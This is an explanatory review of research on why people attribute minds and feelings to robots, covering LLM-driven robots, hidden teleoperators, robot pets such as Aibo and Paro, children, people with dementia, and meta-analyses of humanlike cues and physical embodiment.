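Conversation can suggest a mind even without words. *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs* describes an experiment in which infants of 12 to 13 months watched an adult talk to a box covered in brown fur. The box answered in beeps that rose and fell somewhat like speech. It had no familiar animal shape and said nothing intelligible, but the infants treated it as an agent. Well-timed replies were apparently enough, and Pip's purring and chirping could have the same effect.

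Once a robot uses words, people judge it partly by its grammar. Ali, Green and Iqbal (2024), in *What Am I?*, had 60 people play a guessing game with the robot NAO, which described an animal for the player to pick from a list. For half of the players, NAO confirmed the right answer. For the others, it wrongly rejected the right answer and named a different animal. Half of each group heard correct English and half heard mistakes such as "What I am?", all in the same synthetic voice. After three rounds, players rated the robot from one to five.

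| Robot's grammar | Robot's judgement of the answers | Verbal competence | Intelligence | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Right | 4.53 | 4.07 | 3.87 |
| Correct | Wrong | 4.60 | 3.27 | 3.20 |
| Faulty | Right | 2.67 | 3.40 | 3.73 |
| Faulty | Wrong | 2.00 | 1.93 | 1.73 |

The robot that spoke well but got the answers wrong seemed about as intelligent as the one that spoke badly but got them right. The well-spoken robot scored just above the midpoint for reliability, although it had told people that a correct answer was wrong. However, with 15 players per version, the experiment was too small to rank these two robots. The only significant differences in the intelligence and reliability ratings were between the robot that spoke badly and got the answers wrong and each of the others.

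Ali and colleagues chose mistakes that non-native speakers of English often make, and they cite research in which native speakers judged non-native speakers to be less intelligent. Players may have judged the robot with the same prejudice. Nearly all robots with language models use good grammar, so it is also a poor guide to their quality.

### How a language model speaks through a robot

Abu-raddaha, Bellaire and colleagues (2026), in *Botson*, describe a cheap research robot whose design is simple enough to follow from start to finish:

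1. The user presses a button and speaks. The robot records until it has heard a second of silence.
2. An online service turns the recording into text.
3. A program sends the text to a language model, along with everything said so far and some standing instructions.
4. The model returns a reply of up to about 30 words and one of five labels: greeting, happy, sad, serious or dance.
5. A speech program reads the reply aloud while a small controller moves the limbs through the gesture stored under that label.

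The team add a little randomness to each gesture so that it looks less rigid. Botson makes its sad gesture when the model picks "sad" as the label that best suits its reply, and nothing else in the robot has to change.

The second step discards the user's intonation. If an owner says "I'm fine" in a shaky voice, the model receives the same two words as if she had said them cheerfully. None of the feeling in her voice reaches the model, even though she hears feeling in the robot's. Some newer models take in sound directly and can respond to tone, so this limit depends on the product.

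In a pilot study, six people used Botson and the voice version of ChatGPT to help with a crossword. Both ran on the same language model, GPT-4o, but participants rated ChatGPT 4.33 for helpfulness on a five-point scale and Botson 2.83. They said conversation with ChatGPT flowed better, and they preferred its more natural voice to Botson's deliberately robotic one. The sample is too small to settle anything, but the ratings suggest that delivery can greatly change people's impression of the same model.

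Botson also has a camera, which the team had not yet connected to the language model. A user who saw the lens and heard sensible answers could easily assume that the robot was looking at the crossword. The model might make the same mistake, because its instructions describe it as the brains of a robot and never mention that it cannot see. *Why did My Robot Just Change Personality?* (2026) reviewed instructions that researchers had written for such robots and found that none set out the limits of the robot's body or senses, or told the user that a language model was producing the replies.

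A robot also needs a separate part for memory, because a language model keeps nothing from one request to the next. Botson's program therefore sends the whole conversation again each time. To remember a remark from last week, a robot needs a store of past conversations and a way to find the relevant one. The robot head in *Not Forgotten* (2026) searches a database for remarks similar in meaning to the current one. Without a system like this, a robot could respond tactfully when a user talks about her husband's death, then ask how he is the next day.

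### Do people expect a talking robot to see, remember and fetch?

A person who can chat about last night's match can almost certainly recognise a mug, remember yesterday and carry a plate, so it is natural to infer the other abilities from one of them. In a robot, these abilities depend on separate parts that a maker may leave out. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) uses the term "perceptual belief problem" for the gap between what a robot can perceive and think and what people believe it can.

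People make similar assumptions about robots that don't talk. In one experiment in *Selfhood-attribution in a social context*, participants watched small vehicle-like robots, one of which moved as if sensitive to others. They rated that robot higher for sensitivity to others, and also for learning and helping, which the experiment was not designed to show.

The most direct evidence about speech comes from *Perceived Robot Capability*, by Cha, Dragan and Srinivasa, which predates robots with language models. They made eight videos of a robot fetching a microwave meal while a person washed dishes nearby. The robot either said nothing, warned the person before it moved, asked whether the person had seen a basketball final, or combined the warnings with the small talk. It dropped the meal in half of the eight videos. Each of 186 people watched two videos and rated, from one to seven, how capable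 each robot was of 14 practical jobs, including laundry and child care.

People rated talking robots 4.74 on average for these jobs and silent ones 4.35. That difference is much smaller than the 1.27 points between robots that delivered the meal and robots that dropped it. But speech didn't change the robot's physical abilities, so the extra 0.39 had no basis in what it could do. Speech raised ratings of social abilities far more, from 2.0 to 4.9. Some of that increase was reasonable, since a talking robot can at least pass on information. But the social abilities also included understanding people's emotions and following difficult conversations, and the robot's scripted speech was not evidence of either.

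When the robot succeeded, viewers gave it a higher practical rating if it had made small talk than if it had given warnings (5.59 against 5.18). When it dropped the meal, they rated it lower if it had made small talk (3.93 against 4.14). This reversal was not statistically reliable, but the viewers' comments were consistent with it. Some found the failure at odds with such humanlike talk, while others said the warnings had shown them the robot's limits.

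Few experiments from 2025 or 2026 test whether conversation with a language model makes people expect other abilities, and the closest recent evidence is indirect. In *Understanding Large-Language Model (LLM)-powered Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), people who talked with a robot expected gestures and expressions as sophisticated as its language, while people who used text or voice assistants did not look for such signals. The researchers attributed this expectation mainly to the robot's language, but the comparison suggests that a body was also necessary.

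Sievers and Russwinkel (2026), in *How to express social presence*, compared robots that could only converse with robots that could also see or remember earlier meetings. They asked participants seven questions about social presence, the sense of being with another person. Vision made a significant difference to the answers to only one question, and memory significantly affected only how disturbing the robot seemed. Perhaps people had assumed that a robot that talks so well could also see and remember. The added abilities may also have made little difference to the conversations, or the study may have missed a real effect.

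*What Can You Say to a Robot?* (2025) studied a robot waiter that told people what it could do. It examined how this changed the conversation, but not what people would have expected of the waiter if they hadn't been told. A direct test of whether people overestimate a talking robot would have them chat with it, then ask them whether it could see the mug on the table, remember yesterday's conversation or fetch a glass, and compare their answers with what it could do.

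### When a person is answering

So far the apparent understanding has come from software, but it can also come from a hidden person. Hriscu, Sanfeliu and Garrell (2025), in *AI or Human?*, gave 34 people a version of the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell from a conversation whether the other party is a machine. Participants asked a two-armed robot called IVO about a university building and decided whether to hand it a package. A language model wrote the robot's replies for 17 participants, and a hidden person typed them for the other 17. Everyone did both tasks twice, once with the robot stationary and once with it moving, and guessed after each who was in control.

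| Who was in control | Participant said AI | Participant said human |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 53 | 15 |
| Hidden person | 50 | 18 |

Participants were correct in 71 of 136 judgements, or 52 per cent, which is no better than chance. They said "AI" in 78 per cent of the interactions with the language model and 74 per cent of those with a person, so the low accuracy doesn't mean that the model came across as human. Most participants seem to have assumed that a robot runs on software.

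The experiment also made the human operators resemble a machine. Their replies used the same synthetic voice as the model's, without their own intonation, and Schroeder and Epley's results suggest that this alone would make them seem less human. The operators had instructions to follow and were, if anything, more formal than the model. The researchers had told the model to imitate human operators and delayed its replies to match a person's typing. Participants cited slowness as a reason 70 times when they guessed AI and 20 times when they guessed a human.

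Only two people served as operators, and each participant contributed four judgements that were probably much alike, so the evidence is weaker than 136 independent judgements would be. Hriscu and colleagues also did not ask whether IVO seemed to understand or feel anything. Their results do suggest that a hidden operator can easily go unnoticed, even by people who know there may be one. An owner who hasn't been warned has less reason to suspect one.

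People operate some home robots remotely, which is called teleoperation. The operator sees through the robot's cameras and steers its body, often with a virtual-reality headset and hand controllers. When the company 1X opened orders for its home humanoid NEO in October 2025, it said owners could schedule a 1X employee to guide the robot remotely through a chore it did not know, and that the robot would learn from these sessions.

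Suppose such a robot clears a table but leaves one dirty cup because the owner is still drinking from it. She learns something about the robot only if its software noticed this. If a remote operator did, the robot may take her cup tomorrow when it is working alone. Testing it with 20 ordinary requests would not keep her from mistaking the operator's understanding for the robot's unless she knew which requests it had handled by itself. The operator may also feel sorry for her if she is crying, so the sympathy she senses may be real but come from a person she has never met.

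## Why do robots that act like pets seem to have feelings, especially to children and people with dementia?

A robot can seem lonely or affectionate without speaking or having a hidden operator. It can whimper until somebody picks it up, then settle down and purr. An owner who sees this several times a day will probably say that the robot wants company, as she would about a puppy. People already expect animals to feel things without being able to talk about them, so a robot that behaves like an animal can seem to have feelings even if it doesn't seem very intelligent.

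### A stored number that looks like a need

Suppose that Pip stores a number labelled "loneliness" as well as its "mood". The loneliness number rises by one point for each minute without touch and falls by ten points with each stroke. When it reaches 60, the program plays a whimper and steers Pip towards the nearest voice. After an hour alone, Pip whimpers and comes to its owner. Six strokes take the number back to zero, and Pip purrs. To the owner, Pip looks distressed and then relieved by her stroking, but the program has only raised and lowered a number and compared it with 60.

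In *Eliciting Caregiving Behavior in Dyadic Human-Robot Attachment-Like Interactions*, Hiolle, Cañamero and colleagues describe a system they built on Sony's robot dog Aibo. As Aibo explored a children's play mat, new perceptions raised a variable called arousal. Too many of them made it call for its human caregiver, who could comfort it or leave it alone. Once its arousal had fallen, Aibo went back to exploring, much as a toddler might in an unfamiliar house.

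Other cues imitate a living body. A small motor can raise and lower a robot's flank as if it were breathing, and waste heat from the battery can warm its fur. These cues work even when the robot is otherwise still, as a real cat is for much of the day. Examples from care settings in *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* (Wang, Perugia and colleagues, 2025) include robot pets with a simulated heartbeat and a small humanoid that sways slightly when it isn't talking, so that it seems to breathe.

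When a robot makes sounds without words, its owner has to supply the meaning. In the studies that Wang and colleagues reviewed, some people interpreted a robot cat's meow as a sign of hunger and others as a sign of pain. If the robot said "I'm hungry", people could object that it has no stomach, but a meow contains no specific statement for them to check.

A program can also produce what looks like growing attachment. Suppose Pip keeps a familiarity score, f, for its owner. The score starts at 0, and at the end of each day on which she strokes Pip, the program moves it 2 per cent of the remaining distance towards 1:

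new f = f + 0.02 × (1 − f)

After n such days, f equals 1 − 0.98ⁿ. If the program uses f as the probability that Pip comes when she calls, Pip will come about 13 per cent of the time after one week, about half the time after five weeks, and 87 per cent of the time after 100 days. Because the change is gradual, she will remember Pip as a shy animal that slowly learned to trust her.

Sony's engineers combined several of these methods in Aibo. *An Ethological and Emotional Basis for Human-Robot Interaction* (Fujita, Hasegawa and Takagi, 2002) describes basing its software on models of emotion and animal behaviour. According to *The Robot Dog Fetches for Whom?* (Donath, 2018), Aibo's internal "emotional states" and sensor readings together triggered its actions. If someone held out a hand, Aibo would probably offer a paw, but it might hesitate or ignore them, depending on its recent experiences.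 Owners could reinforce the behaviours they liked, so each Aibo gradually became different from the others. The engineers also designed it to react at once to a loud noise but pause before responding to certain other things, as though it were thinking.

Masahiro Fujita, Aibo's main inventor, suggested making a robot pet partly because it would be easier to build than a useful household robot. Nobody would expect it to hold a conversation or rely on it for an important job. The designers also kept Aibo visibly mechanical, partly to lower people's expectations so that its lifelike movements would impress them more.

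People also interpret a robot's failures differently when it acts like a pet. An owner thinks a voice assistant that ignores a command is broken, but she may think a robot dog that does the same is sulking, so a faulty microphone can make the robot seem to have more of a mind. Even in ordinary play, people assume that a pet has feelings. Donath points out that people play fetch mainly because the dog enjoys it, and she asks why anyone would play it with a robot that enjoys nothing.

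### What Aibo's owners wrote

Friedman, Kahn and Hagman analysed 6,438 postings in online Aibo forums for *Hardware companions?* (2003). The owners were writing to one another, so no researcher had prompted them to talk about feelings. Members often described Aibo as a piece of technology (75 per cent), but they also described it as having mental states (60 per cent), as a social companion (59 per cent) and as lifelike (49 per cent).

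These descriptions overlapped. One Aibo owner wrote that the technology had fascinated him at first but that he now cared about the robot "as a pal". In the same message, he counted it as part of his family and wondered how strong his attachment was.

Far fewer postings, 12 per cent, treated Aibo as having moral standing, for example by saying that it had rights or deserved respect (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012, *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now*). Donath adds that many owners who said they loved their Aibo also liked being able to turn it off when they went on holiday. They would hardly have done so if they had thought it might mind.

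Owners swapping tips about Aibo may never have had reason to discuss whether it could suffer, so the low figure does not prove they thought it couldn't. The writers were also enthusiasts who had paid about $1,500 for a robot and joined a forum to talk about it. *Robotic Pets in Human Lives* (Melson, Kahn and colleagues, 2009) reports that there were 182 of them, so the thousands of postings reflect the views of a fairly small group.

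Some owners stayed attached to their robots for years. Sony stopped making Aibo in 2006 and stopped supporting the old models in 2014, and former engineers opened private repair shops. In 2015 a Buddhist temple in Japan held a funeral for 19 Aibos, and the head priest said the ritual would let their souls leave their bodies. Donath compares the ceremony with Japanese farewell rites for useful objects, including broken sewing needles and old spectacles. A family could therefore send an Aibo to the temple out of gratitude, without believing that it had ever felt anything. But Donath also points out that Aibos, unlike needles, were designed to seem conscious.

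### What children attribute at different ages

In Kahn, Friedman and colleagues' *Robotic Pets in the Lives of Preschool Children*, 80 children played with an Aibo and with a stuffed dog of about the same size. Half were roughly three to four years old and half five to six. An interviewer asked them questions as they played, such as "Can AIBO feel happy?" and whether it was all right to hit it. The researchers also filmed the children and counted what they did.

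| | Aibo | Stuffed dog |
|---|---|---|
| **Children's answers** | | |
| It is alive | 25% | 20% |
| It has biological properties, such as eating | 46% | 48% |
| It has mental states | 66% | 64% |
| It can be a friend | 76% | 82% |
| It has moral standing | 63% | 67% |
| **Number of times observed** | | |
| Affection | 294 | 310 |
| Trying to get a response | 683 | 180 |
| Fright or wariness | 143 | 1 |
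| Rough treatment | 39 | 184 |
| Making it move or "speak" | 20 | 207 |

Aibo's sensors, motors and moods made no real difference to what the children said about it. About two-thirds attributed mental states to the robot, but just as many attributed them to a stuffed toy. Without that comparison, researchers could easily have attributed the whole effect to Aibo's technology.

The children behaved differently towards the two dogs. They put a ball in front of Aibo and told it to kick, but they picked up the stuffed dog and hopped it towards its toy. Kahn and colleagues doubt that the children were pretending in the same way with both dogs, and they take the flinching as evidence that children thought Aibo might be a threat. But a child may flinch from any toy that suddenly moves, and doesn't need to hop a robot across the floor if it can walk. The children correctly expected Aibo to respond,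 but their behaviour is weak evidence of whether they thought it could feel.

In Melson, Kahn and colleagues' *Children's behavior toward and understanding of robotic and living dogs*, 72 children aged 7 to 15 spent time with an Aibo and with an Australian Shepherd. They touched the real dog more and stayed closer to it. More of them attributed mental states, sociality and moral standing to the real dog, but over 60 per cent attributed each of these to Aibo.

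In the study that Jarrett (2009) describes in *What do children make of robot dogs?*, each child spent 45 minutes with a robot dog and 45 minutes with a real one. More than 80 per cent talked to the robot and gave it commands as often as they did with the real dog, and nearly half petted its hard body gently at least once. The children were no more willing to say it was all right to hit the robot than the real dog.

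On the study's overall measure, 76 per cent of the children gave moral standing to Aibo and 86 per cent to the dog. Kahn and Kanda's team later criticised that measure, although Kahn had worked on it. Two of its five questions asked whether it would be all right to throw Aibo away or destroy it, and a child might object to destroying an expensive computer too. This may partly explain why the 76 per cent for Aibo is so much higher than the 12 per cent in the owners' forums. The children were also answering direct questions, while the owners chose what to write about.

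Jarrett reports that older children tended to see Aibo as less real. In *Dogs or Robots* (2004), Bartlett, Estivill-Castro and Seymon found that adults saw Aibo as more like a machine than a dog, but that going through the defining features of a robot did not persuade children to agree.

In 2012, Kahn, Kanda and colleagues reported figures for particular ages, though for a talking humanoid called Robovie, not a pet. Ninety children each spent 15 minutes with the robot, which showed them an aquarium, played a guessing game and asked for a hug. An experimenter then interrupted the game and put the robot in a closet, while it protested that this was unfair and that it was scared of the dark. Afterwards, the children answered questions for about 50 minutes.

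| Children who said that | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robovie is intelligent | 93% | 73% | 70% |
| Robovie has feelings | 67% | 70% | 43% |
| Robovie can be sad | 70% | 73% | 46% |
| Robovie can be their friend | 83% | 87% | 60% |
| It was wrong to put Robovie in the closet | 57% | 70% | 37% |

Children aged 9 and 12 were about equally likely to say that Robovie had feelings. The 15-year-olds were less likely to say so, though more than two in five did. On a four-question scale of the mental states children attributed to Robovie, the 15-year-olds scored lower than the younger children, a medium difference (d of about 0.6).

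Robovie had just told the children that its feelings were hurt, so some may simply have believed it. Robots that plead not to be switched off also suggest in words that they have feelings, whereas a robot pet leaves people to infer this. A hidden person controlled Robovie throughout. When the interviewer mentioned this possibility, 81 per cent of the children rejected it, so many of those who called the robot intelligent were unknowingly crediting it with a human operator's work.

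The children did not treat Robovie as a person either. Nearly all (98 per cent) said it would be wrong to put a person in the closet, but 54 per cent said the same about Robovie. All of them said it would be fine to put a broom there. Only 14 per cent said that nobody could own Robovie. When asked whether it was alive, 38 per cent would not say yes or no, and one child called it "half living, half not".

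A robot's expressions can influence children without any spoken plea. In a pilot study reported in *Emotionally Expressive Robots*, Zibetti, Palmer and colleagues (2025) had 22 primary-school children make a necklace with QTRobot, a small humanoid with a face on a screen. When a child offered it a bead, the robot looked happy or sad, using its face, its body or both. The child could then use the bead or choose another.

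The children kept the bead when the robot looked happy, or replaced it when the robot looked sad, in 241 of 264 turns. Using face and body together made no significant difference, but agreement was already above 90 per cent and had little room to rise. The children may have wanted to cheer the robot up, but they may equally have taken a smile to mean "correct" and a frown to mean "try again". Replacing the expressions with green and red lights would help distinguish these explanations.

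Kahn and his colleagues argue that children develop a sense of fairness and concern for others through give and take. They worry that a robot that only partly imitates a living partner may hold back this development if it replaces time with people and animals. Kahn was more hopeful about old people who can no longer look after a real pet, according to the University of Washington's *Can mechanical pets teach kids life lessons* (2002). Donath sets out an opposing view, that compassion grows with practice, whether or not the thing a child cares for can feel it. Sessions of 15 or 45 minutes can't settle this. Researchers would have to spend years following children who live with robot pets.

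### Watching someone hurt a robot

People who think a robot feels nothing may still wince when somebody kicks it. In Yang, Li and colleagues' *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025), 201 adults each watched one of three videos lasting about 35 seconds. In one, a person breaks the legs off a spider-like robot one at a time. In another, people kick and push a two-legged robot until it falls. In the third, people hit, shove and taunt a robot the researchers call Unitree.

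Viewers reported more anger on average for the two-legged robot (4.19) and Unitree (4.12) than for the spider (3.04). Based on the published figures, both differences have an effect size (d) of about 0.6. Viewers also felt more guilt after watching the two-legged robot than after watching the spider. The researchers say the same of Unitree, but that difference was not significant at the usual threshold in their own comparison.

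Yang and colleagues conclude that people feel more protective of robots that look more human. The videos can't establish this because they showed different kinds of abuse as well as different robots. Viewers might have been angrier about kicking than about dismantling, whatever the robot looked like. The paper also describes Unitree as a humanoid in one place and as a four-legged, animal-like robot in another, so it is unclear how the Unitree results relate to appearance.

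Software that analysed viewers' faces through their webcams detected more brief expressions of anger during the two-legged robot's video than during the others. But the average was only 0.42 per person, so most of those viewers probably showed none, and a few expressive people could account for the difference.

The viewers' written comments are more informative about whether they thought the robots could feel. Some said that the spider could not feel pain. One of its viewers wrote, "I did irrationally feel bad for it." Others compared the treatment to bullying a child or torturing an animal. Many objected to the people in the videos rather than to any suffering by the robot, reasoning that someone who enjoys mistreating a machine might go on to mistreat a person. Anger at cruelty to a robot is therefore poor evidence that a viewer thinks it has feelings.

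Yang and colleagues also describe earlier research in which people's brains showed a similar pattern of response to the abuse of a robot and the abuse of a human, but the response to the robot was much weaker. In other experiments, people were less willing to switch off a robot that seemed intelligent and agreeable. Seeming intelligent can therefore protect a robot too, although robot pets are protected mostly by seeming vulnerable.

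### People with dementia

An adult who feels sorry for a kicked robot can usually remind herself that it is a machine, but dementia can make that harder. Care homes are among the main places where people use robot pets. Wang and colleagues searched ten years of research and found 26 studies of how people with dementia responded to a robot in the same room. The studies covered 558 people and 21 robots, most of which resembled animals. The robots included Paro, a furry seal that coos and moves its head and flippers, and the battery-powered cats and dogs sold as Joy for All.

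Some of the people treated the robots as if they had bodily needs. They asked about feeding the cat and emptying its litter box. One woman with severe dementia repeatedly touched a crying baby robot's crotch and tried to undress it, apparently to check its nappy. Others treated the robots as if they had feelings or intentions. One person said that a robot cat was "a bit worried" at first but calmed down after a while. A hospital patient called Max watched Paro look at him, coo and wag its flippers, and concluded that it liked him.

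Carers sometimes encouraged these attributions. One staff member told Max that she thought Paro liked him, and asked what it was trying to say. Of the 13 studies that reported how carers or researchers talked about the robot during a session, five included remarks that suggested the robot was alive, and eight included neutral or truthful explanations. Only seven of the 26 studies described how anyone had introduced the robot. A resident who says that the seal loves her may be responding to its eyes and cooing, or repeating what a nurse has just told her.

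The same person may also see the robot differently at different times. One participant recognised a robot cat as a machine on some days and took it for a real cat on others, depending partly on its purring and breathing. In another study, care staff said that most residents knew their robot was not a real animal but often changed their minds when it moved. One resident expressed both views in a single remark after noticing that a robot cat could not walk: "the poor cat has got two broken legs. Good job it's not real!"

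Wang and colleagues suggest that a purr or a face prompts a quick, intuitive judgement that something is alive, which slower reasoning can then correct. In dementia, they suggest, this correction may fail more on some days than on others. That would fit the way people waver over whether a robot is alive, but none of the studies tested the explanation. The team also stress that people without dementia talk to robots as if they were alive, and that someone who knowingly plays along is not deceived. They are concerned about people who do not realise that they are suspending disbelief.

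The review can't show which cues cause these responses, because residents experience several cues at once. A Joy for All cat, for example, has fur, purrs, turns its head and rolls over. Wang and colleagues warn that the links they draw between particular cues and responses are mostly hypotheses, and they call for experiments that change the cues. Researchers could give residents the same cat with its purr switched on in some sessions and off in others.

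Several studies suggest that people in the later stages of dementia are more easily misled, but the evidence is thin. Only 14 of the 26 studies reported how severe participants' dementia was, and those 14 included 22 people with severe dementia. Most descriptions of what a person seemed to think also came from carers or researchers. People with mild dementia can often explain their own views, and Wang and colleagues want researchers to ask them.

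### Do robot pets help?

Many of the studies report that people became calmer, happier or more talkative with a robot. Most of these findings describe what staff or researchers noticed, without measurements or a comparison group. Only nine of the 26 studies measured changes numerically. Four found a statistically significant benefit, and none of them used Paro. The only robot pet among them was Pleo, a toy dinosaur, which made nine people more alert.

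Three of the four studies that used only Paro were very small, with 7, 10 and 11 people. They reported comfort and better mood, and the one with 11 people also reported less pain and better sleep. The fourth, by Wendy Moyle and colleagues, covered 138 people, who each had Paro to themselves for 15 minutes three times a week over ten weeks. Wang and colleagues list its main result as variation between individuals.

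Those 138 people were part of a much stronger study, a randomised trial that Moyle's team ran with 415 residents of Australian care homes. Some homes received Paro, some received a version of the seal that did not move or make a sound, and the rest continued with usual care. In video recordings, residents with Paro showed more pleasure and less agitation than those receiving usual care. Compared with the motionless seal, the only difference was that residents engaged more with Paro, for example by talking to it and looking at it. A standard questionnaire on agitation showed no difference between the three groups.

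Much of the comfort may therefore come from holding something soft or from a new activity. Wang and colleagues raise the possibility that robots help because people overestimate them. If that were the main reason, the working Paro should have had a clearer advantage over the motionless one, unless residents attributed feelings to both, as the preschool children did with Aibo and the stuffed dog.

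There is also a little evidence that robot pets can benefit autistic children. In *Robotic animals might aid in the social development of children with autism*, Stanton, Kahn and colleagues had 11 children aged five to eight play with Aibo and with a mechanical toy dog that could not sense or respond to anything. The children spoke more words to Aibo. Both dogs were machines, so the difference suggests that Aibo's responses mattered, but the study covered only a single session and can't show whether the children went on to talk more to people.

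Robot pets can also cause distress. Some people with dementia became upset when they thought a meowing robot cat was asking for something they could not provide. One resident screamed and went looking for her robot dog after staff took it away to clean it and change the battery.

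## How large are the effects, and does a physical body add to them?

Many of the experiments on eyes, movement and voice tested one robot on a few dozen people, so chance alone could make a cue look much more powerful than it is, or useless. A meta-analysis reduces this problem by pooling many experiments. Researchers convert each result to a common scale, often the effect size d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread). By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. They then average the effects, giving larger studies more weight. If Pip's purr had an effect of 0.9 on ratings in a study of 20 people and 0.3 in a study of 180, the average weighted by number of people would be 0.36.

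An average is most useful when the studies roughly agree. Disagreement beyond what chance would produce is called heterogeneity, and researchers often report it as I², the percentage of the variation in results that chance does not explain. If I² is near zero, the studies may all be measuring the same effect. If it is above 75 per cent, an average of 0.36 could combine opposite reactions, such as some people enjoying a robot's purr and others finding it annoying.

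### How much humanlike design changes people's responses

Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch (2021), in *A meta-analysis on the effectiveness of anthropomorphism in human-robot interaction*, pooled 187 effects from 78 studies with about 6,000 people. They use "anthropomorphism" to mean humanlike features in a robot's design, and found that having more of these features had a medium overall effect, at 0.50.

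For each effect, the last column of the table gives the chance that a random person who met the more humanlike version scores higher than a random person who met the other one, assuming that scores follow a bell curve. With no effect, the chance would be 50 per cent.

| | d | Chance of a higher score |
|---|---|---|
| **All effects** | 0.50 | 64% |
| **By outcome** | | |
| Perceived intelligence | 0.65 | 68% |
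| Trust | 0.73 | 70% |
| **By type of cue** | | |
| Several cues together | 0.70 | 69% |
| Movement | 0.65 | 68% |
| Communication | 0.58 | 66% |
| Humanlike description alone | 0.05 | 51% |

Humanlike design had no reliable effect on empathy or on how safe people thought the robot was. It seems to raise people's opinion of a robot's intelligence more than their sympathy for it. Some of the increase in trust and perceived intelligence may be justified, since a gesture that shows where a robot is about to move makes it easier to work with.

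The description had a tiny effect, which suggests that NAO's behaviour, more than what the experimenters said about it, made the autonomous version seem to have more agency. It would be unwise to assume that the effect is equally small when a nurse tells a resident with dementia that the robot seal loves her.

The effects varied widely between studies, so a maker who adds eyes to a particular robot can't count on an effect of 0.50. Roesler and colleagues also left out studies of the uncanny valley, the unease people can feel when a robot looks almost human. Diel and colleagues (2021) pooled 247 effects from 72 such studies and found an average of 1.01 on a scale very close to d. The 0.50 figure may therefore overstate the appeal of humanlike design for the most realistic robots. This omission matters less for robot pets, few of which look almost human.

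### Are faces and movement the strongest cues?

Xu, Chen and You (2023), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to a Credible and Socially Present Robot*, pooled studies of trust and of social presence (the sense of company). They used a different scale, r, on which 0.1 is small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large. Cues had an average effect of 0.17 to 0.18 on social presence and 0.14 to 0.17 on trust, which correspond to a d of roughly 0.3 to 0.4. They give ranges because they calculated each average twice, first counting results reported only as "not significant" as zero, then leaving them out.

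They found an effect on trust about half the size of the one Roesler and colleagues found. They also counted studies of chatbots, voice assistants and characters on web pages, which is one likely reason for the difference.

The meta-analysis concludes that faces and movement have stronger effects than other cues, and advises designers to prioritise them. For social presence, facial cues had a large effect of 0.69, but this figure comes from a single experiment in which 24 people judged a collaborative robot with and without gaze. Movement had an average effect of 0.24 to 0.30. Three of the four movement results come from the same paper as the gaze result, and the largest of the three concerned whether the robot kept moving while idle. The fourth comes from a study of 110 people that compared a social robot's gestures with other movements and found almost no difference. The ranking for social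 presence therefore depends heavily on one paper about a workplace robot.

The average effect of appearance on social presence was close to zero, at 0.07 to 0.08, but individual results varied widely. In a study of 35 people, a humanlike robot produced much more social presence than an animal-like one (r of about 0.64). In another, with 48 people, a stick figure on a web page produced much less than plain text (about −0.39). Averaging these two results doesn't help predict what a furry body would do for Pip.

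The evidence on trust is broader. Language, movement and facial cues had small to medium effects on trust, while voice and appearance had smaller ones. University students responded less to the cues than other participants did, so experiments on students may underestimate the effect on ordinary buyers.

Xu and colleagues' "other" category has the most interesting results for owners of robot pets. In one experiment, 80 people in South Korea met Pleo, a toy dinosaur, with either warm or cool skin. Warm skin increased social presence by a medium amount (r of about 0.37). A robot whose battery warms its fur may therefore seem more like company.

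### Do cues work better on a physical robot?

In *Embodiment Matters in Social HRI Research* (2023), a meta-analysis of 41 studies, Roesler and colleagues found that humanlike cues changed people's behaviour only when the robot was physically embodied rather than, say, shown on a laptop. The cues' effect on what people reported showed no such dependence, as Esterwood, Guan and colleagues (2025) note in *Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?*.

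This limits what picture studies, such as the one on robots with and without eyes, can show. People who met real robots might well give similar ratings, but pictures are a poor way to find out whether they would treat the robots differently.

Xu and colleagues similarly found that cues affected trust more when the robot was physically present. Physical presence made no difference to the cues' effect on social presence. However, they were comparing separate studies, and those with a robot in the room may also have used different tasks or participants. The best test is an experiment that varies both the cue and whether the robot is physically present.

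*A Robot by Any Other Frame* comes closer to that, and its results point the other way. How a robot behaved and how the researchers presented it influenced how much of a mind people thought it had in a virtual environment, but not in the real world. Perhaps a real robot gives people so much other information, including its size, motor noise and delays, that an introduction influences them less. So a body may strengthen the effect of cues on what people do without making people more likely to believe that the robot has a mind.

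### Does being in the same room matter by itself?

The embodiment hypothesis is that people respond more strongly to a co-present robot, a physical one in the same room, than to the same robot on a screen or in virtual reality. A body gives a robot more ways to communicate. *Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots* (Deng, Mutlu and Matarić, 2019) mentions how close the robot stands to a person and how it uses its eyes.

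Early experiments supported the hypothesis that a physical body adds to these effects. In one, people moved books around with a humanoid robot that was either in the room or on live video. They greeted it and cooperated with it either way, but when it was in the room they gave it more personal space and were more likely to carry out an unusual request. The result was the same when the experimenters added three-dimensional information to make the video robot's gestures clear, which suggests that the difference wasn't just due to the gestures being harder to read on video.

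Neither behaviour is good evidence that people saw more of a mind in the robot. Unlike a picture, a machine with moving arms can hit someone who stands too close, and people also keep their distance from moving objects that have no mind, such as a swinging gate.

*The benefit of being physically present* (Li, 2015) surveyed 33 experiments of this type. Robots in the room were more persuasive than robots on a screen, and people viewed them more positively and performed better with them. People responded in much the same way to a physical robot shown on a screen and to an animated character. Li concluded that the difference comes from sharing a room with the robot, not from the robot having a physical body somewhere else. Li recorded the direction of each effect but did not calculate an average size, so the survey can't show how much presence adds.

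Esterwood and colleagues calculated averages from 34 studies that compared a physically present robot with the same kind of robot on a screen or in virtual reality, though far fewer studies could contribute to each result. They use "anthropomorphism" for the human qualities people attribute to a robot, and "engagement" for how much a person wants to keep interacting with it. Negative numbers in the table apparently mean that the virtual version scored lower.

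| Outcome | Studies pooled | People | Average r | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropomorphism | 11 | 642 | −0.01 | −0.18 to 0.15 |
| Social presence | 9 | 376 | −0.12 | −0.41 to 0.16 |
| Engagement | 9 | 402 | −0.19 | −0.41 to 0.04 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and Esterwood and colleagues conclude that virtual robots are viable alternatives for research. The table supports this much better for anthropomorphism than for the other two outcomes. For anthropomorphism, the confidence interval (the range of average differences that fit the data reasonably well) includes only fairly small differences in either direction. For social presence, it extends from a large advantage for the co-present robot to a small advantage for the virtual one, which is too wide a range to show that the two are equivalent.

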